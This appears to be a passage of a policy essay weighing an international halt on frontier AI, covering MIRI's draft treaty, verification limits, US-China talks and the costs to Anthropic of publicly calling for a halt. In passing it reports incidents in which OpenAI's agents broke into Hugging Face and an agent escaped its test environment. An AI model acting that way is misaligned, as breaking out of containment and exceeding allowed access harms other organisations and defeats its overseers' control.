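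MIRI's draft leaves this problem in place. Inspections of suspicious sites need the consent of both council members, China and the United States, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. Each could also block sanctions against itself. The draft lets a member attack without the council's permission, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so many governments would doubt that anyone would do it.

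Nobody can force a great power to keep an arms control treaty. The Soviet Union had reason to keep the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because the United States could rebuild its missiles if the Soviets cheated. A halt on AI could work in a similar way, with each side ready to resume development if it caught the other training a large model. That threat would deter cheating only if each side could detect a violation before the other gained a decisive advantage, which is harder to guarantee with AI than with missiles.

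Whether a halt would hold also depends on what the two governments believe about superintelligence. They have little reason to cheat if they accept MIRI's view that it would kill everyone, including its builders, but an enormous reason if they expect whoever builds it first to dominate the world. IGP assumes something like the second belief when it says that states would defect to gain military and business advantages. IGP may be right about what governments believe now, but the incentive to defect comes partly from that belief and could change if the belief did.

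Smaller countries would be easier to deal with. The draft would let members sell AI chips to one another but would normally bar them from selling to non-members, so a country that stayed out would struggle to build large data centres. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. That seems plausible for most countries but less so for Russia or India.

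IGP also objects that a working pause would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. MIRI admits that governments could abuse some of the powers in its draft, but replies that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would hold far more power than any inspector. The 16-chip limit would affect almost no individuals, since few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. AI researchers would lose much more of their freedom, because American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in their organisations.

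MIRI cites American controls on encryption, which the government relaxed in 1996, as a precedent for restricting dangerous research. IGP cites the same controls as an example of a government misusing national security claims to keep a useful technology from its citizens. The controls failed, and strong encryption is now standard in smartphones. This suggests that suppressing AI algorithms would be hard too, although the comparison is limited because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips and encryption does not.

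### How long it could last

A halt becomes harder to maintain each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. If that progress continued in secret or abroad, training that took two years on 16 chips would take about three days after five years. Inspectors would then need to watch much smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. The drafters don't know whether that would be possible, and say it would be wrong in any case.

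MIRI's limits were a year old by November 2026. On the same trend, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then have been enough to train a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3, although MIRI had deliberately set the limit below the compute used to train that model. The council could lower the limit, but only if both members agreed.

This is why MIRI also wants a ban on research, which may be the weakest part of its plan. Inspectors would probably notice a secret project with thousands of chips, but they might easily miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary equipment, as the drafters acknowledge. A single discovery can also badly damage the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

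Whether the halt is feasible therefore depends greatly on its length. Over two years, unchecked progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of nine, and inspectors could probably adjust. Over 20 years, the factor would be more than three billion, so the halt would depend almost entirely on the ban on research. MIRI says its halt might have to last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they are not confident it would be enough.

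Some arms control treaties have lasted for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty held for about three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of violating it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. Most people consider it a success, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built them too. The halt MIRI proposes would fail if even one country stayed out or withdrew and then built the AI it prohibits.

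The draft also lets countries keep their chips, so a country that withdrew could start training almost immediately. If members had destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The drafters decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth the extra risk, and that governments would be more likely to sign if they could keep their chips.

### What Beijing says

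President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had discussed a mutual warning system, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to set one up. They will also hold regular talks, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

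*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The difference is minor, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general. Both texts give the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither government promised to limit anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

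Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. A few days later, a Chinese government spokesperson said China was willing to continue the talks (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Beijing Review, 2026). During the visit, the state newspaper China Daily had published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), which suggests that Beijing wanted readers abroad to see it as open to cooperation.

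China gives up little by talking about human control, and none of these statements proposes a halt. The Fudan researchers doubt there will be one. They write that major states treat rapid progress in AI as a matter of national security and that "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also warn that states could use calls for a pause as rhetoric against their rivals. Their view is not official policy, but it supports Amodei's forecast, and they probably know Chinese politics better than he does.

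They apply the argument to every major state, while Amodei applies it mainly to authoritarian ones. Judging by the public record of 2026, an American who wanted a treaty would find the White House at least as hard to persuade as Beijing. China might find a halt attractive because it is behind. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

### What Washington and London have done

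The American government has acted on AI several times in 2026, mostly through voluntary measures. On 2 June Trump signed an order letting developers give officials confidential access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. IGP reports that an earlier version would have allowed 90 days.

Ten days later, the Fudan researchers report, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The order covered access to models, not training, and was meant to protect American security. But it shows that Washington can quickly restrict a leading company when it wants to, so a lack of power over American developers is not what prevents a halt.

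At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the government was considering making the commitments binding. For now, the accord creates no legal obligations, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes. Auditors, like embedded evaluators, can help with a halt, but the companies did not agree to slow down.

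Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. An American ban would not bind China, but a treaty would need a domestic law of this sort to back it, and Congress would find it easier to pass one if it had already debated a draft.

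On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, and Burnham's principle is very close to what Xi said in Washington. Governments can all support the principle because it doesn't yet require any of them to stop developing AI.

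These measures resemble the early stages of a plan that Scher and colleagues suggest for governments not ready for the full treaty. The plan starts with openness and trust-building, and adds restrictions as political support grows. Judging by the Cold War, the later stages could come quickly or very slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and in August signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they did not agree to scrap a whole class of missiles until 1987.

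Governments can also agree on less than a complete ban, as they did in the 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A first agreement on AI could cover only training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, which intelligence agencies can probably already find. It would allow more dangerous work than MIRI wants, and better methods would gradually weaken it, but it would be far easier to check.

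### Stop first, or keep the lead

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before it has a deal, and to resume slowly only if talks with China fail. Lifland cites MIRI's draft as one possible model for the deal.

The American pause comes before the talks because China has little reason to believe American promises. Any government can say it wants to slow down, but one that only wanted to win would not give up part of its lead. A real pause would therefore give Beijing stronger evidence of American intentions than a speech would. It would also keep American models from getting more dangerous during the talks.

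A halt would be difficult to negotiate because talks are slow and the American lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates at most about a year. The first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, signed in 1991, took nine years of on-and-off talks. The Fudan researchers add that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. China could also keep talking, agree to nothing and use the time to catch up.

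Washington could guard against this by asking early for something that is hard to fake. For example, it could give China a month to declare its largest data centres and let inspectors into a few of them. MIRI thinks agencies could locate the large sites within days or weeks, so a false declaration would be risky. If China refused, the United States would have lost about a month of its lead but would have learned a good deal about Beijing's intentions.

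Amodei would keep the export controls on chips during any talks, so that democracies stay ahead and lose little if the talks fail. He can argue that China has more reason to negotiate when it is short of chips. But a Chinese official could reasonably see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind, and could regard an American proposal for a joint slowdown as another such attempt.

The export controls that Amodei defends could be combined with an agreement to halt. MIRI's draft would normally allow members to sell each other chips under supervision, while sales of chip-making machines would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. The United States could therefore keep its controls during the talks and offer to relax them if China accepted inspections. This would work only if Washington was willing to give them up.

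### What companies can and cannot change

Leading companies have some influence over the obstacles to a halt, though more over some than others. They know better than any government how to tell training from ordinary use, and they could let inspectors test their methods in working data centres. Anthropic promised in June to research verification, and such research could make cheating easier to catch.

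IGP doubts that this is the main problem. When its researchers tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, they found that people knew what the body should do, and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic has offered to help with the easier part. MIRI agrees that political will is lacking, but its researchers believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. Both that belief and Amodei's claim that leaders wouldn't act are forecasts.

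AI companies can influence political will more in Washington than in Beijing. American officials regularly meet the companies' chief executives and rely on them for information about the technology, while Chinese officials have reasons to be suspicious of them. The Fudan researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They conclude that this makes Anthropic a less persuasive advocate of a global pause. Other American companies would have a similar problem, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the eight companies that supply AI for the Defense Department's classified networks.

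## What a public call by Anthropic would have cost and achieved

Anthropic could ask governments for an international halt and keep building until they agreed to one. In early December 2026 Amodei came closer to this than he had before. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause in frontier development if it was global, verifiable and included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement could last. He preferred other ways of slowing AI, such as national regulation, export controls on chips and limits on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

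Halt advocates use "international halt" to mean a verified freeze that includes China. So a week after calling a pause undesirable, Amodei accepted that he would back one under the right conditions. He still has not asked any government to start negotiating one.

### Why asking is cheaper than stopping

A company that pauses alone loses its lead at once, and it loses most if nobody follows. If it only calls for a pause, it keeps training and selling its models. It may lose some goodwill if governments ignore the call, but if they agree, its rivals have to stop on the same day, so it keeps its place among them.

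Anthropic would still lose a great deal of expected growth in a halt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. After a halt, it would have to pay for this by selling the models it already had. Calling for a halt would therefore be expensive for Anthropic only if the call succeeded.

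A public call would require little sacrifice from Anthropic, which is also why people would call it hypocritical. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, the political columnist Yglesias (2026) writes that nearly everyone outside the field assumes that people who thought AI development was dangerous wouldn't be doing it. When AI developers warn about the danger, most listeners conclude that the warning is marketing or a bid for favourable regulation.

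Rich people who campaign for higher taxes on the rich but pay only what the law requires face a similar complaint. Their position is consistent, since one person's extra payment would hardly change the national budget. Anthropic's position would be harder to defend, because building more powerful models adds to the danger it wants governments to stop, whereas paying no extra tax does no new damage. But Anthropic already faces this complaint for building AI while warning about it. A call for a halt would at least give it an answer when people ask what it wants done.

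### Investors

Anthropic made its milder statements at a sensitive time. It raised $65 billion from private investors in late May 2026, according to the Fudan University researchers. On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and three days later it published the report in which it asked for a pause option.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
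| Late May | Private funding round | $965 billion |
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for a pause option | No new price |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | No new price |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First day of trading | Above $2 trillion at the open, $1.75 trillion at the close |

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first indicated, and sold 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, puts the total raised at $107.3 billion, including a private sale to buyers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

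The statements may still have lowered the IPO price, which might have been even higher without them. But investors who explained their doubts did not cite safety. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes a fund manager who found the valuation "too rich" given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or Anthropic's protection from competitors. A research firm that thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion was also questioning the valuation.

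Two days after the September essay, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported that neither Anthropic's business nor investors' fear of missing out had changed since the week before. Anthropic could still earn a great deal from models it was already selling, and slower development might even improve its finances by reducing its computing costs. Primack also noted that anyone who believed the accusation of regulatory capture had a reason to buy the shares.

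Investors also made Anthropic's offering the largest on record after reading a much starker warning in its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of advanced AI and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. The State of AI, a news site, points out that five years of talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped to set it apart from rivals. Putting the warning in a prospectus was riskier, because a company can be sued over what it tells investors there.

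Investors may have been relaxed because they did not expect Anthropic to slow down much. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will do the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Investors who believed that a call from Anthropic could bring about a halt would have reacted differently.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt would wipe out half of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value, and that a public call from the company would raise the chance of a halt by one percentage point. The company's value should then fall by about $9 billion, or half of one per cent. The shares fell by about 4 per cent between the opening and midday on their first day of trading, so a drop of that size would be hard to notice. If the call raised the chance by 20 points, the loss would be $175 billion. Shareholders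 would lose a lot only if they thought the call would make a halt much more likely, which is also when it would be most worth making.

A call made before the offering could have reduced the amount Anthropic raised. If it had pushed the share price down from $83 to $70, the same number of shares would have brought in nearly $13 billion less. By Mowshowitz's account, the company already had $131 billion on hand, so it could have gone ahead with less, though perhaps not for long at the rate it plans to buy computing power.

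The new shareholders cannot easily punish Amodei for speaking, either. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its stated public purpose against profit. But the founders have their own money at stake. In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Oreskovic (2026) expected the offering to make all seven founders billionaires, along with numerous employees and early investors.

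### Customers and recruits

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Growth slowed after June. Mowshowitz puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Together, these figures imply roughly $5 billion in the first quarter and $12 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled between those quarters.

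He blames the slowdown on users disliking several of the new Claude models and on an impressive rival model from OpenAI. He also cites claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He does not mention the June report. The export order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models that month may also have hurt sales. These figures are almost no evidence of the September essay's effect, because Amodei published it 18 days before the quarter ended.

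A different dispute better shows what a principled stand can cost. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The Defense Department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Fudan researchers report that Anthropic said in court this would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. According to Nolan, the company also warns in its prospectus of customers delaying or cancelling purchases. Revenue still grew thirteenfold. Business customers have less reason to worry about a supplier calling for a halt than about a ban on dealing with that supplier, provided the halt would leave existing models on sale.

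A public call could have helped or hurt recruitment. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety but left within months. Joe Benton, quoted by ABC News, writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". Such researchers might be more willing to work for a company that was publicly trying to end the race. Many of Anthropic's staff signed the July petition. Other engineers might not want to join a company that was asking governments to stop its next model, or might worry about the value of their shares. Nobody has published evidence on which group is larger.

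### Washington

After September, the clearest downside of a public call was political. Trump attacked calls for AI safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He wrote that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and that critics of AI should beware. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that Amodei and Altman could control the pace of their own work without new regulation.

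Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company listed possible investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. It also said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

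The fight over military use shows that these fears are realistic. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Defense Department's designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. That dispute was over the terms of a contract, and the administration might do more to a company that campaigned against its whole approach to AI.

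Still, the administration had started the fight months before Anthropic said anything about a pause, so statements about slowing AI can't explain all of its hostility. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new models in June, eight days after the report on the pause option, officials cited national security. The Fudan researchers joke that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read the report closely and decided to act. Even after Trump insulted Amodei in September, Anthropic was among the companies at the White House for the accord at the end of the month.

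A call for an international halt would probably have provoked a stronger reaction. In the same post, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a halt would mean that nobody won. Anthropic's defenders worry about this cost most, with good reason, because the company can't get even the smaller measures it wants unless officials listen to it.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves, so Amodei's September plan included possible government waivers. The lawsuit that followed Altman's endorsement suggests that even public support carries some risk.

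Asking the government to stop every AI company is lobbying, not a deal with competitors. American courts have held since the 1960s that companies may lobby for laws, even jointly and even when the laws would reduce competition. Someone could still sue, but a request to governments is legally safer than most of the alternatives. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop could look much more like an invitation to collude. Antitrust law is therefore a poor reason for Anthropic to keep quiet about a treaty, though it is a reason to be careful about bargaining with OpenAI or Google.

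### Suspicion of hype and self-interest

People accused Anthropic of exaggerating for profit after each of its statements in June. When Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of marketing by fear. Critics on both the left and the right did so. The New Republic contrasted his warnings with the company's nearing a $1 trillion valuation, and mocked his plan for protecting humanity from "the products that are making him rich". In July, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called his proposals a route to regulatory capture and singled out their effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Another Washington Examiner article, *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, repeated the term "doom trolling".

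People who know the industry were also suspicious of the report on the pause option. The Fudan researchers cite Gary Marcus, who called it a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned faster programming under human supervision. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. Altman had earlier dismissed the company's warnings as "fear-based marketing".

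Mueller's question would be just as fair if Anthropic asked for a full halt. A halt would protect today's leading companies from new competitors and let them keep selling their existing models without paying to develop better ones. Anthropic could weaken the suspicion by supporting terms that helped its competitors, such as one allowing smaller developers to catch up to the limit.

Critics already accused Anthropic of self-interest when it was asking for very little, so it had less reputation to protect by keeping its requests small. Calling for a pause probably would not have made it look much more self-interested to the New Republic.

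### What earlier statements achieved

Past statements can also suggest what a call might have achieved, though they are imperfect tests because so much else was happening.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no company carried out the requested pause. The letter helped make a pause a topic of public discussion, though ChatGPT's release four months earlier would have started a debate about AI anyway. Amodei did not sign the letter. Halt advocates can argue that it lacked the support that might have mattered most, while their opponents can argue that one more signature would not have helped, since the first 30,000 achieved nothing.

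Anthropic's June report also had little visible effect on its rivals. The Fudan researchers note that Google and Meta released new products in the same week, and that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, five days after publishing the report. These releases are weaker evidence than they look, because companies plan releases well in advance and Google's came out the day before the report. But nothing in the following weeks suggests that anyone slowed down. Two days before the report, OpenAI had argued that elected governments should decide the pace of AI, and that there were only preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement.

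The June report became an accidental test of a public call, because several news organisations reported that Anthropic was calling for a pause and many people reacted as though it had. Investors were not alarmed, customers did not visibly leave, and governments and rivals did not respond with a pause. If a real call drew the same reaction, it would do Anthropic little harm and have little effect. A deliberate campaign would have been different, though. Within days of the report, Clark was saying on television that Anthropic would keep building, and officials who read the text could see that Anthropic was asking them for very little.

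After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society a chance to catch up, as The Straits Times reports. He had earlier spoken of fear-based marketing, and the escape of his own company's models probably did more to change his tone than anything Anthropic had written. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and gave the incident as a reason.

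Coxon's resignation on 8 September became national news within days. Yglesias, who had followed AI safety for years, admits that he thought little of it at first, because he already knew that the companies were full of people who feared their work might kill everyone. He thinks other people paid attention partly because the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents had made a catastrophe feel more real, but more because Coxon had done what an ordinary person would expect of someone who held his beliefs. Yglesias is not sure, though, that every worried employee should resign.

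Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, and the uproar may well have affected the timing. But the resignation may not have been why he wrote it. His stated reasons were the July incident and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He had already signed the petition on pacing, and he could have been planning the essay for weeks.

The reaction to the essay came much faster than the one in June. Within hours Altman changed OpenAI's policy, promising that it would also accept embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" without committing to anything.

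No company other than Anthropic is known to have slowed its training because of the essay. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training eight days later, but because an agent had got out of its test environment again. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November and said that no particular incident was responsible. The argument of the September essay is the best explanation for that delay.

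### Two readings of September

Halt advocates see September as evidence that Anthropic had missed an opportunity for years. A researcher who had been at the company for four months got senators' attention by resigning. Amodei, the chief executive, then asked the industry to slow down, and his two best-known rivals agreed the same day. Halt advocates argue that if he could do that with a moderate essay, he might have done far more by asking for a halt, and asking earlier, before the industry had trillions of dollars at stake. Instead, in 2025 he was telling interviewers that a pause was impossible. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson about individuals, writing in a heading of his reply to Scott Alexander that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm "obviously works".

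The opposing reading is that Amodei's rivals agreed because he had asked for so little. A company that accepts embedded evaluators gives up some privacy and office space. Altman could do that without delaying any model, and it was the only one of Amodei's three proposed steps that he accepted at once. If the essay had demanded an international halt, Altman would have had to either refuse or ask governments to shut down his main line of work. Trump was furious even at the moderate proposals the essay did make.

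Neither reading explains the difference between June and September very well. In June Anthropic asked only for the option of a pause, which was more moderate than anything in the September essay, but its rivals hardly responded, so moderation alone was not enough. The advocates can't credit the stronger wording of September either, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and Coxon had resigned. Most likely, accidents made people willing to listen and the statements gave them something specific to agree to. Altman's change of tone in July, before the essay, supports this.

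If that is right, the timing of a call matters at least as much as its strength. A call in 2023 would have come from a much smaller company, at a time when no AI had done anything very alarming by itself. It would have done Anthropic little harm and might have changed little, but it would have given the company a consistent record to point to later. Advocates could reply that governments need years to get ready for a treaty, so even an early call with no immediate effect might have left them better prepared in 2026.

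September 2026 was a much better moment. The public was paying attention, some politicians were talking openly about extinction, and Xi Jinping was due in Washington eleven days after the essay appeared. Journalists would have found it hard to ignore a chief executive who asked both governments to put a verified halt on the agenda, though the governments might easily have ignored the request. China's foreign ministry answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had asked for slower progress and for continued export controls against China in the same essay. Beijing might have been more receptive to a proposal that bound both countries equally, but Trump gave no sign that he would have been.

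A call in September could therefore have been useful even if it failed to produce a halt. Members of Congress who wanted to debate a ban could have quoted the head of a leading AI company in support, and other chief executives would have had to explain why they disagreed. But Anthropic might have lost its place at the White House a few weeks later, and with it some influence over an accord that the government was thinking of making binding. How someone weighs these benefits against that risk depends mostly on how much they think the accord is worth.

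### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, thinks it is a mistake to wait for Amodei to get this right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says, considers him better than Altman or Musk, and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry decide how it should be regulated, and he notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

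Karpf thinks that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He points out that the company was preparing for its share offering and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Primack reports that Anthropic might have thought going public would make it safer, because a public company has to be more open. Anthropic also needed the money to keep up with its rivals, which fits Karpf's criticism.

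Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator working in the same office, with the same skills and a fifth of the salary, will sooner or later apply for one. He expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble the one between Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm, and Enron, the energy company whose books it had approved and which collapsed in 2001.

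Some of this is too harsh. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he proposed a law under which public agencies could block models, so he doesn't want the industry simply to regulate itself. METR has also published at least one finding that Anthropic's critics found useful, about how much the company's development had sped up. An evaluator that was already captured would have had reason to play that down. But the concern about pay and careers is serious, and a legal requirement to admit evaluators would not remove it unless the law also specified who paid them.

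Karpf wants governments to act without waiting for the industry's permission. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Karpf's position is also a reason not to give too much weight to what Anthropic says. If governments ought to decide, advocates might do better to try to persuade legislators than one chief executive.

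The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Legislators listen to Amodei whether or not Karpf wants them to, and by telling them that a halt is infeasible, he makes it harder for them to choose one. If he asked governments to negotiate a halt and left the terms to them, he would give up more control over the pace of AI than he has proposed giving up so far. Karpf would still have reason to watch Anthropic's lobbyists once officials began drafting the terms, given how the company treated California's AI safety bill.
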